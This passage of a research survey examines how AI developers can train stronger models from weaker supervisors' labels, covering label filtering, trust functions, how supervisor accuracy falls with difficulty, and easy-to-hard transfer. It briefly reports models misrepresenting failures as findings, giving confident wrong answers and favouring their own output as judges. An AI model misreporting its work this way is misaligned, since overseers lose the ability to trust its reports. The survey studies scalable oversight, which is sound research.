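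In practice, Cheng and colleagues estimate s(x) from the supervisor's labels. If a problem passes a threshold, they label it with the corresponding answer, whatever its original label was. The method corrects some labels and discards others. For example, if the supervisor says yes to an easy question 98% of the time, the method changes any no label for that question to yes.

In the running example, a bound of 0.5 on both error rates means keeping a question only if more than 75% of its labels agree. With many labels per question, this rule keeps the easy questions, where 98% agree, and the medium ones, where 80% do. It drops the hard questions, where 60% of labels agree on the wrong answer. All the retained answers are correct. A student that learns them and guesses on hard questions is 95% accurate, compared with 90% for one that learns the supervisor's most frequent answer to every question.

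If the hard questions involve a misconception, so that 95% of their labels agree on the wrong answer, the same rule still keeps every question. Then 10% of the retained answers are wrong, the same as without a filter. This does not contradict the theorem, because the assumed bound of 0.5 was false. A correct bound of 0.95 would require 97.5% agreement, which excludes the misconception but also the medium questions. So the guarantee depends on knowing how wrong the supervisor can be on the worst problems, which the supervisor's labels do not reveal. Cheng and colleagues also suggest estimating the bounds from labels on similar problems, but they assume that the two error rates on each problem add up to less than one, and under the misconception they add up to 1.9.

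Fewer hard questions pass the filter because labels agree by chance. If developers collect 20 labels per question and require at least 15 to agree, about 13% of the original hard questions pass. Nearly 99% of those have the wrong answer, because a wrong majority is much more likely than a right one to reach 15. The retained set is still 98.5% correct, so developers could easily miss these errors if they checked only overall accuracy.

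### Restoring the problems that the filter removes

Even a perfect version of this filter removes every problem for which s(x) lies between the thresholds. The retained examples no longer have the same support as the problems in use, and collecting more retained examples does not fix this. Cheng and colleagues therefore ask a trusted source to label a small random sample of the discarded problems. They assume these labels match those of the true Bayes classifier.

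Without trusted labels, developers need some other strong assumption, because different truths can produce the same supervisor labels. Im and Grigas proved that if the supervisor's two error rates can add up to as much as ρ on a problem, any method that uses only the supervisor's labels has a worst-case excess risk of at least ρ/16. This lower bound holds even if other problems have answers that are certain, which could help to estimate the error rates, because those rates can differ from problem to problem.

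The trusted sample restores the support, but it contains too few of the discarded problems. If the filter keeps 90,000 questions from the running example and an expert labels 100 of the 10,000 hard ones, each expert label must represent 100 questions. Cheng and colleagues correct for this with importance weights, which they choose by kernel mean matching. This method makes the weighted average of the training problems' features match the average over all the problems. It needs no further labels because it uses only the features.

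This step assumes that the training labels follow the true rule. Distilled labels do not strictly follow it when the true answers are uncertain, because they always give the more probable answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the difference but note that it does not change the Bayes classifier. When the true answers are certain, the assumption holds exactly.

Their experiments, which used artificial errors, show how much trusted labels can matter. On synthetic data with error rates of up to 49% in each class, a classifier trained on filtered labels averaged 89.5% accuracy. Adding three trusted labels raised this to 98.4%, while adding the same three to the unfiltered data gave 88.7%. On a small image dataset with error rates of up to 50%, filtering alone reduced accuracy from 68.7% to 64.5%. The full method, with 20 trusted labels, reached 75.6%, compared with 83.1% when training on clean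 labels.

Weighting can be harmful if the filter lets wrong labels through. In the example with 20 labels per question, hard questions make up 1.5% of the retained set and 10% of the questions in use. If there are no trusted labels, weights that restore the original mix would raise the share of wrong answers from 1.5% to nearly 10%.

Other filters cause the same kind of selection bias. A common method for noisy labels trains the student on the examples it currently fits best, on the theory that it learns correct labels before it memorizes wrong ones. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, tested this on three classes arranged in concentric circles, with more label errors toward the top of the picture. After ten passes through the data, the method mostly selected points from the bottom, where the labels were clean.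 Berthon and colleagues call this covariate shift and consider it hard to correct by weighting because, in their view, that requires the unknown probabilities of the true labels. Cheng and colleagues avoid that requirement by assuming the retained labels already follow the true rule.

Developers can also reduce the weight of doubtful labels instead of discarding them. In *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* (Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022), an example's weight is

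1 ÷ (1 + p(d − 1)),

where p is the probability that the supervisor's label is wrong, and d is the student's loss on the wrong label divided by its loss on the right one. If p = 0.4 and d = 6, the average loss on the supervisor's labels is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 times the true loss, and the weight of one third corrects it. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate p and d from a small set of correctly labeled examples, using how confident the supervisor and the student are. This keeps hard problems in the training set. But a weight that applies equally to all of a problem's labels cannot change which label is most frequent, so a student that sees many labels for the hard questions in the running example would still learn the wrong answers.

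### Trust functions

When the supervisor is a language model, developers can also use its internal activations to judge whether a label is correct. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small neural network, the trust function, to estimate the probability that the supervisor's answer is correct from its last-layer activations at the answer's final token. The network is trained on the supervisor's answers to source problems with known answers. Developers then apply it to the supervisor's answers to unlabeled target problems and train the student on the answers with the highest scores.

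Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this in three domains. For world knowledge, they trained the filter on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and applied it to five other multiple-choice benchmarks. For mathematics, they trained it on the MATH dataset and applied it to OMNI-MATH, then tested the students on problems from AIME, a competition for strong high school students. For chess, they used separate sets of puzzles from the same source, so the filter did not have to transfer to a new distribution. The supervisor was usually the smallest model in its family, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the students had up to 14 billion.

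Within each comparison, every method selected the same number of examples. One baseline sampled the supervisor's unfiltered labels at random, except in mathematics, where it sampled at random within each difficulty level. Others selected the labels to which the supervisor assigned the highest probability, those for which it reported the highest confidence, those on which two supervisors agreed, or those that a public reward model scored highest. Not every baseline appears in every domain. A final group of students trained on the same number of true labels.

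The study reports recovery, which is the student's improvement from training as a share of its improvement with true labels. Averaged over the pairs of supervisor and student in each domain, the results were:

| Domain | Pairs | No filter | Supervisor's answer probability | Trust function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 8 | 69% | 71% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 81% | 82% | 91% |
| Chess | 8 | 83% | 90% | 97% |

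The trust function did better than no filter in all 20 pairs. Unfiltered labels already recovered most of the improvement in every domain, and the filter added 10 to 31 percentage points on average. The gain varied widely between pairs. Filtering raised recovery from 12% to 96% for the largest OLMo student on world knowledge, but from 96% to 110% for one Qwen student in chess. Showing the supervisor five worked examples before measuring its answer probabilities was a much stronger baseline on world knowledge, with an average recovery of 88%.

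Recovery uses the untrained student's score as its baseline, whereas PGR uses the supervisor's. In chess, untrained students scored zero, often because they failed to write a valid move, so recovery includes gains from learning the format. The largest OLMo student solved 41.5% of puzzles after training on filtered labels and 54.5% after training on true ones, a recovery of 76%. Its supervisor solved 28.5%, so the student's PGR was only 50%.

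In mathematics, unfiltered labels may look better than they are because Qwen models can improve in reinforcement learning even when the rewards are wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore ran another test, with Gemma as the supervisor and Llama as the student. Without training, Llama solved 45.8% of the test problems. Training on unfiltered labels reduced this to 43.0%, and training on the supervisor's most probable answers reduced it to 41.3%. Using the trust function to filter labels raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% Llama reached with true labels. The trust function had learned from grade-school problems but worked on competition problems, which is also evidence that a filter can transfer to harder problems.

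Purity, the share of retained labels that are correct, was 0.98 for world knowledge and 0.95 for chess with the smallest Qwen supervisor, but 0.69 for OMNI-MATH. Almost a third of the retained OMNI-MATH labels were wrong, so that training set still has concept shift as well as a distorted mix of problems. Even when recovery is high, a filter may not have isolated the true rule.

Some of the benefit comes from which problems are kept rather than how accurate their labels are. In chess, the trust function tended to keep easier puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose puzzles at random but matched the filtered set's mix of difficulty, the two smaller students did better than with the original mix, and the two larger ones did slightly worse. When they kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, the largest student solved 43.6% of the test puzzles,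 compared with 44.1% with the supervisor's moves and 39.9% with official answers to randomly chosen puzzles. So the filter helped that student mostly by selecting useful puzzles. However, the official answers are imperfect, and where they differed from the supervisor's moves, a chess engine often rated the supervisor's move higher.

The method can be repeated, with each student supervising the next. At the end of such a chain, the largest student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, four percentage points more than when it learned directly from the smallest model.

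The experiments also gave the filter some help that developers may not have. For world knowledge and mathematics, the researchers used true labels from the target problems to decide how many examples to keep, though not which ones. Their alternative is to set the threshold using a small labeled sample of target problems. If n of these problems score above a threshold and a share e of their labels are wrong, then for a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

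e + √(log(1/δ) ÷ 2n).

For chess, the researchers used 3,000 labeled puzzles to choose a threshold, aiming for at most 10% errors with 90% confidence. The threshold they chose kept about 16% of the puzzles and met the target on held-out data. About 470 of the labeled puzzles scored above it, so the second term was 0.05. But they had compared 3,000 thresholds, and correcting for this would raise the term to about 0.10, leaving no room for observed errors. No threshold passed the corrected test. Using fewer candidate thresholds or a separate labeled sample would help, but the guarantee would still require true labels for the kind of problem being filtered.

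### Confidence, agreement and the student's own answers

Simpler filters use only the supervisor's outputs. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) measures each label's uncertainty by its entropy, finds that entropy is related to accuracy, and obtains better students by filtering on it. When people provide the labels, developers could ask how confident they are, but someone with a misconception may be very confident. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) also warns that annotators' confidence may reflect personal biases, and that skewed confidence values can harm the classifier.

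*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement by sampling ten answers to each mathematics problem from the supervisor. A stricter agreement threshold made the retained labels more accurate, but it reduced the problems' average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale and the share from counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. As the threshold rose, students improved at first and then got worse, because losing hard and unusual problems eventually hurt them more than removing errors helped.

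Shi and colleagues brought back the discarded problems by having the newly trained student answer them and keeping only its consistent answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 75.2% with unfiltered labels, 80.3% with filtered ones and 81.5% after this second round. Keeping all the student's new answers did not help. The second round serves the same purpose as the trusted labels of Cheng and colleagues, but its labels come from a student trained mostly on easier problems. If the student has the same misconception as its supervisor, its consistent wrong answers will pass the filter.

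Selective supervision goes further and replaces some of the supervisor's labels with the student's own answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the student knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer; otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. Compared with ordinary training on the labels of a small Qwen supervisor, this raised PGR from 45% to 71% on science questions, from 18% to 41% on yes-or-no reading questions and from 21% to 45% on commonsense reading questions.

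This method keeps every question, so it does not lose support. But it still uses the supervisor on the questions hardest for the student, where the supervisor may also be least reliable. It works best if the student and the supervisor have different knowledge. Where the student already has the right answer, its own answers add no new information about the truth, but they do prevent the supervisor's errors from overriding that knowledge.

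### Whether a filter still works on harder problems

Like a belief model, a learned filter needs training problems with known answers and must then work on problems that nobody can check. Part of the difficulty is that as the supervisor becomes less accurate, a smaller share of the retained labels is correct, even if the filter is just as good at telling right from wrong. Suppose a filter always keeps 80% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, 99% of the retained labels are correct, but if the supervisor is right 10% of the time, only 47% are.

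Uzunoğlu and colleagues report what their trust function kept from OMNI-MATH at each level of difficulty. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor, the figures were:

| Difficulty | Problems available | Share kept | Retained labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 71% | 76% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 31% | 61% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 9% | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 4% | 16% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 2% | 21% |

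These percentages come from an automatic answer checker. A second check by a language model accepted more answers, which raises overall purity to the 0.69 reported above. The filter rightly rejected most answers to the hardest problems, but the few it kept were mostly wrong. Problems at difficulty 4 and above made up two thirds of the pool and an eighth of the retained set. Weighting the retained examples to match the pool's mix of difficulties would reduce the share of correct labels from 65% to 35%. Stronger supervisors raised purity at difficulty 4 and above only to around 40%.

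Changing the type of task can be worse. When the researchers trained a trust function on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, its AUC was 0.56, barely better than chance. AUC here is the probability that a correct label scores above a wrong one. Training on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, gave an AUC of 0.92. Lang, Huang and Li found a similar limit. Their classifier, trained on science questions from the ARC benchmark, had an AUC of 0.89 on another set of science questions but only 0.48 on grade-school mathematics. Training on the mathematics problems themselves raised this only to 0.69, so transfer was not the only obstacle.

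Research on whether detectors that find errors from a model's activations transfer to new tasks also gives mixed results. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), detectors trained on mathematics had an AUC of about 0.55 on ARC, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for detectors trained on ARC itself. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), transfer depended on direction. A detector trained on judging whether one sentence follows from another had an AUC of 0.93 on trivia questions, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.59 on the sentence task. The results were more encouraging in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), where detectors trained on simple sums were up to 85% accurate at finding arithmetic errors in worked solutions to grade-school problems. These solutions were more complex than the sums, but each step used the same kind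 of calculation.

A filter can also look accurate because it has learned to recognize hard questions instead of wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests for this by controlling for features of the question. Activations improved the AUC by 0.15 over the model's answer probabilities alone, but by only about 0.05 once the comparison included question features. The study also compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, where difficulty cannot help tell them apart. The detector ranked the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, against 52% for answer probabilities and question features together, so it had also learned something about correctness. But a simple classifier that read the same stretch of text did just as well, so the activations may not have contained any information beyond that text.

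A filter that recognizes only difficulty can remove hard problems from the training data, but it cannot provide correct labels for them. That would require a filter that can tell right answers from wrong ones among equally difficult problems.

Developers can test for that ability by measuring purity separately at each level of difficulty. If a trusted source can label even 20 of the hardest retained problems, a purity of 20% will be easy to distinguish from one of 90%. Without a trusted source, discarding the hardest problems is safer than keeping the few that pass the filter, and especially safer than giving those few extra weight.

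## How quickly do supervisors' labels get worse as problems get harder?

A student trained on enough labels for yes-or-no questions learns the right answer where the supervisor's accuracy, a(x), is above one half, and the wrong answer where it is below. So it matters how fast a(x) declines as problems get harder, and whether it falls below one half on the problems developers care about. To plot the decline, researchers first need a measure of difficulty.

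### Measuring difficulty

The simplest way to measure a problem's difficulty is to ask people how hard it looks. These ratings need no answers, but experts can misjudge what other people find hard. A solve rate is the share of a group of people or models that gets the problem right. It depends on the group, since most lawyers may be unable to answer a question that most chemists can.

Item response theory, which designers of standardized tests use, separates the difficulty of a problem from the ability of the people who attempt it. In its two-parameter version,

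P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k(v − b))),

where v is a person's ability and b is the problem's difficulty, on the same scale. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The discrimination, k, sets how sharply success depends on the gap between the two. If k = 1, a person solves 73% of problems one unit below their ability and 27% of those one unit above it. If k = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. For a given supervisor, k therefore says how quickly accuracy declines.

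The formula needs care with yes-or-no questions. As written, it implies that everyone's accuracy falls to zero on hard enough problems, so every supervisor would eventually be wrong almost all the time. Test designers often add a floor for guessing, c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + exp(−k(v − b))).

With c = 0.5, accuracy can never fall below one half, so the 40% in the running example is impossible. Either version fixes in advance whether the supervisor's usual answer becomes wrong, which is what we want to find out. It is safer to estimate the difficulties from other people's answers and then look at the supervisor's raw accuracy at each level of difficulty.

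It matters that the difficulty score comes from those other people, because a score built from the supervisor's own errors makes the finding circular. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time on every problem. Researchers collect five labels per problem and call a problem hard if at most two are right. By chance, about 16% of problems qualify, and their labels are only 36% accurate. Another 17% have five right labels and look perfectly easy. Accuracy seems to fall from 100% to 36%, which is below one half, even though the supervisor is equally accurate on every problem. Fresh labels for the "hard" problems would be 70% accurate.

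Choosing problems that models get wrong also selects for problems with wrong answer keys. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that image classifiers tend to get wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of them are mislabeled. A supervisor who recognized every picture would score only about 64% against those labels.

### Accuracy in producing answers

Some tasks have a scale of difficulty that doesn't depend on anyone's errors. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *Lost in Context* (2026) reports how often several language models from 2025 solved the puzzle. The last column of the table shows how often a solver would succeed if it had a 0.23% chance of a slip on every move. I chose that rate to match Claude Sonnet 4.5's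 success rate at eight disks.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Constant slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| 6 | 63 | 80% | 96% | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 52% | 82% | 74% |
| 8 | 255 | 22% | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 3% | 16% | 9% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Accuracy can therefore drop sharply within a few steps of difficulty even if the solver's error rate on each move stays the same. These errors would occur at different moves on different attempts, so the correct solution could still be the most common one at 16% accuracy.

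The best-known figures for people on hard problems come from GPQA (Rein et al., 2023), a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The experts' accuracy rises to 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognized afterwards, so about a quarter of their errors look like slips. The popular "Diamond" subset is less useful here because it favors questions that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, and this selection itself lowers the non-experts' accuracy.

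### Judging an answer instead of producing one

Supervisors of capable models judge answers more often than they write them. Few people could unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone can check, letter by letter, that it makes "acknowledgements". When the supervisor is a judge, the problem X includes the proposed answer, and the true label is "right" or "wrong". The supervisor can err by approving a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or turning down a right one (a false rejection). In training, false acceptances reinforce mistakes, while false rejections mostly waste good work.

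Judging an answer is no easier than producing one if the supervisor has to solve the problem to check the answer. Suppose a supervisor solves a multiple-choice question correctly with probability p and accepts a proposed answer only if it matches their own. They reject a right answer whenever their own is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p. They accept a wrong answer only if they made the same mistake, which happens with probability (1 − p) ÷ (K − 1) if there are K options and their mistakes are spread evenly among the wrong ones.

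| Supervisor solves | False rejections | False acceptances, 3 options | False acceptances, 10 options | False acceptances, same mistake every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 45% | 10% | 90% |

As problems get harder, supervisors mainly reject more correct answers if there are many possible answers and mistakes are scattered among them. If the supervisor shares a misconception with the student, the supervisor also accepts more wrong answers.

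### How well people spot wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) provides baseline evidence about human judges. The researchers tested language models on five types of task and asked people to check a sample of the answers. The paper measures difficulty by features of the problems or by people's ratings, instead of by the models' errors. In a first human study, participants said how likely people were to fail. The researchers then fitted a two-parameter logistic curve to convert each difficulty measure into the percentage of people expected to fail.

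| Task | Measure of difficulty | Example | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 | 35% |
| Anagrams | Number of letters | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | 50% |
| Geography | Obscurity of the city | Largest city less than 98 km from Altea | 93% |
| Science | People's ratings | Missing reagents in a chemical reaction | Nearly 100% |
| Transforming information | Length of text and amount of editing | Alphabetical list of drugs from a patient's history | 65% |

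So many questions are near the top of the scale because most participants were non-experts. The percentages are expectations, not observed failures, and the researchers advise against reading much into small differences.

In the second human study, participants marked a model's output as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a range of difficulty in which people rarely mistook a wrong answer for a right one. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. They found no such range in geography, science or the transformation tasks, even among easy questions. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, volunteers typically accepted between 10% and 40% of wrong answers.

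People could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more answers to them, even though the models made more errors on those questions. If reviewers accept right and wrong answers at fixed rates, a larger share of the answers they accept will be wrong when the model makes more errors. For example, if they always accept 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, 3% of the answers they accept are wrong when the model is right 90% of the time, and 39% are wrong when it is right 30% of the time.

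This is a reason to check how a study defines its error rates. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) defines false acceptance as the probability that a proof is wrong given that the verifier accepted it. That rate describes the quality of the training data and would be 3% and 39% in this example. The rate used here is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer given that it is wrong, which describes the supervisor and would be 25% both times.

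The same paper combines eight reviews of each proof pessimistically and measures how many good proofs this rejects. If a single rejection is enough to reject a proof, and each reviewer independently misses a flaw half the time, all eight miss it 0.4% of the time. But if each reviewer also independently rejects 5% of valid proofs, together they reject 34% of them. A flawed proof still passes if all eight reviewers share a misconception that hides the flaw.

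If a supervisor declined to answer hard questions, developers would have reliable labels for an easier mix of problems, which is covariate shift. The *Nature* study suggests that developers cannot count on language models to do this. The newer, fine-tuned models in the study avoided fewer questions than their predecessors and gave plausible wrong answers instead, and avoidance barely increased with difficulty. Even at the lowest level of difficulty, no model in the LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy. The study's models date from 2020 to 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Human judges may now do worse than they did in the study, because better models may make mistakes that are harder to see.

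### How well models judge other models

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested that possibility with models as the judges. Fifteen language models (GPT-4o and 14 open models) each made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. The same models then judged a sample of the solutions, balanced between right and wrong where possible, without seeing the correct answer. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the average solve rate of all 15 models and used it to divide the problems into four equal groups.

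Verifiers recognized right answers less often as problems got harder. Their detection of wrong answers showed no consistent trend, which resembles the 10-option column in the table above. The explanation also seems similar, since verifiers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were judging. The researchers used another model to read GPT-4o's reasoning and found that 39.1% of its false rejections on hard problems involved a mistake in its own reference answer.

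One cause may be that the study counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, even if the reasoning is flawed, while verifiers were instructed to look for any mistakes. On hard multiple-choice questions, many right answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to 10% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, more than two thirds of its right answers are luck, and a verifier that rejects them for bad reasoning is following its instructions. Luck is a less likely explanation in mathematics, where the answers were open-ended and the trend was the same.

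On some hard reasoning questions, verifiers had a balanced accuracy, which weights right and wrong answers equally, below the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison strategy can cause this when a question has few options. A verifier that uses this strategy and always gets a three-option question wrong will reject every right answer and only half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%.

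The solver's capability had a much clearer effect on error detection. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of wrong solutions by the small Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes, whereas stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. This may be the more worrying result for supervision, because a verifier can come to accept most wrong solutions as the student improves, even if the problems get no harder.

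Two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their thinking modes, caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones. Both write long chains of thought before giving a verdict. The absence of a trend in other models may therefore be specific to models that reason briefly, which are no longer the strongest verifiers.

The study's measure of difficulty is partly circular, because each verifier contributes to the solve rates. The effect is limited, since solving and judging are separate tests and each verifier is only one of 15 models. But when a verifier judges an answer by solving the problem itself, the solve rate already includes some of the errors the study is meant to explain. Calculating each verifier's difficulty scores without its own solutions would remove its direct contribution. The researchers repeated their main analyses with an estimate of difficulty that doesn't use correct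 answers, and found the same trends.

### Checking the work of frontier models

People can check difficult work more reliably if they have more time and information than a typical supervisor. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), annotators, most of them with advanced graduate training in mathematics, checked frontier models' solutions to open-ended problems line by line. They had official solutions, and each annotation went through three rounds of review, in a process that took more than 500 hours. The models' solutions usually began correctly and went wrong after a few steps, so a reviewer who checked only the beginning would often approve a flawed solution. The labels are a good standard for testing other verifiers, but they don't show how accurately the same experts would check solutions without an official one.

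Outside mathematics, mistakes can look like results. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded their output as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran with so small a token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A reviewer who read only the conclusion could easily have accepted it. The best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, and a person still had to find and fix each mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met Epoch's standard for employees.

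Replacing the human reviewer with a model can introduce another bias, because models may favor their own output. Greater capability may not fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more advanced models were no less biased toward their own output, and sometimes more biased.

Some apparent self-preference may be due to difficulty, because a model that cannot solve a problem may approve any plausible wrong answer, including its own. Researchers can separate the two by comparing how often a judge approves its own wrong answers with how often it approves another model's wrong answers to the same questions. Either way, a supervisor that resembles the student is likely to approve the mistakes they share, as in the last column of the solve-and-compare table.

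### What an average accuracy hides

Even a perfect curve of accuracy against difficulty would leave the main question open. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time on hard yes-or-no questions, they may be making random slips on all of them, or they may have firm misconceptions about 40% of them. The relative signal strength is positive everywhere in the first case. In the second, the usual answer is wrong on 40% of questions, and the strength there is zero, the lowest value that the measure can take. Here are four supervisors with the same average:

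| Accuracy on hard questions | Average | Second label right, if the first was | Usual answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 100% on three fifths, 0% on the rest | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 90% on half, 30% on half | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| 75% on four fifths, 0% on the rest | 60% | 75% | 80% |

Repeated labels immediately distinguish the first two supervisors. Two labels per question can't distinguish the last two, even though a student that learned their usual answers would be right on 50% of questions in one case and 80% in the other. A third label helps, because all three labels would be right on 38% of questions for the third supervisor and 34% for the fourth. About 600 questions would usually be enough to detect that difference.

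The *Nature* study contains a measure of this kind for models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues put each question to a model in up to 15 different wordings. Their "prompting stability" averages two probabilities, that a right answer stays right under another wording and that a wrong one stays wrong, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 100. If a(x) is the model's accuracy on question x across wordings, the score equals

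100 × Var(a(x)) ÷ (ā(1 − ā)),

where ā is the average accuracy. The four supervisors in the table would score 0, 100, 38 and 38. Fine-tuned models were generally more stable than the raw models they came from. If such a model is the supervisor, rewording the questions and taking a vote will therefore remove fewer of its errors. The measure doesn't show whether a model gives the same wrong answer each time, which matters when there are more than two options.

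There is little evidence of this kind for people. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), two annotators judged whether a model's reasoning about a factual statement was correct. After a further round of checking, the researchers revised 65 annotations across 106 cases, so people's first labels can contain many errors that a second look will catch. But a correction round doesn't produce new, independent labels, so it can't show how often different people working separately would make the same mistake.

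A direct test would use hard questions whose answers become known later, for example because an experiment finishes, a bug surfaces in a program or a proof checker settles a theorem. Before the answers were known, several people would label each question independently, since one person asked repeatedly may just remember their first answer. Researchers could later calculate what share of the labels was right for each question, and how often the majority was wrong at each level of difficulty. They should also fix the list of questions in advance and report how many remain unsettled. Questions that can be settled within a few years may be easier than the rest, in which case a curve based only on those would overstate supervisors' accuracy.

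## Does a rule learned on easy problems carry over to hard ones?

Developers who cannot trust the labels for hard problems can train on easier ones and rely on the student to apply the same rule to both. Researchers have tested this with true labels throughout, so that only the problems change between training and testing. They train a student on easy problems, test it on hard ones, and compare its score with the zero-shot score, which is what the same pretrained model gets without this training. Often they also compare it with the score of a copy trained on hard problems.

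### Results from 2023 and 2024

Burns and colleagues ran such a test on chess puzzles from the website Lichess. Each puzzle has an Elo rating, which rises when strong players fail to solve it. The researchers fine-tuned models of several sizes on up to 50,000 puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1,300. They then tested the models on puzzles rated above 2,000. Fine-tuning helped somewhat beyond the training range, often raising accuracy on puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2,000, the models did about as well as they had zero-shot, or slightly worse. The rating is an imperfect measure of difficulty for this task, because it reflects the whole sequence of moves and the models predicted only the first.

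On language tasks, a question counted as harder if only larger models could answer it reliably. For a fixed number of training examples, including harder questions usually raised accuracy, but large models often did well after training on easy questions alone. Transfer looked even better when GPT-4 judged difficulty, but that may be an artifact, because GPT-4's mistakes would put some hard questions into the easy training set.

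Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mostly used measures of how hard a question is for people. For example, they split four datasets as follows:

| Dataset | Easy training questions | Hard test questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU (five science and technical subjects) | High school | College |
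| StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia) | 1 to 2 reasoning steps | 4 to 5 steps |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 2 to 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

They report the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (easy-trained accuracy − zero-shot accuracy) ÷ (hard-trained accuracy − zero-shot accuracy).

All three accuracies are measured on hard questions. SGR uses the untrained student as its baseline, as do the recovery figures for trust functions. With eight or ten easy examples in its prompt, Llama 2 70B recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on all six human measures of difficulty. On ARC and MMLU, easy examples worked as well as hard ones. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar results except on GSM8K, where transfer was weaker.

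Prompts recovered less of the gap when the difference in difficulty between their examples and the test questions was larger. On college questions, prompts with eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and prompts with third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Ten examples cannot teach a model college chemistry, so it must have learned the subject in pretraining. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples bring out this knowledge, perhaps by encouraging the model to use an internal representation of truth that is the same for easy and hard questions. But SGR can also be high when even hard training helps little. For example, a model that scores 60% zero-shot, 64% after hard training and 63% after easy training has an SGR of 75%.

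The same paper compares training on easy questions with training on hard questions that are labeled less accurately. The researchers mislabeled some MMLU training questions, giving college questions twice the error rate of high school questions. Once the error rates reached 10% for high school and 20% for college, a classifier trained on the high school questions did better on college questions than one trained on college questions.

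### Using an evaluator trained on easy problems

A student's ability to check solutions might carry over to hard problems even if its ability to write them does not. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 4 and 5 as hard and used only solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 to train generators, which write solutions, and evaluators, which estimate whether each step is correct. Both were Llemma models with 7 or 34 billion parameters.

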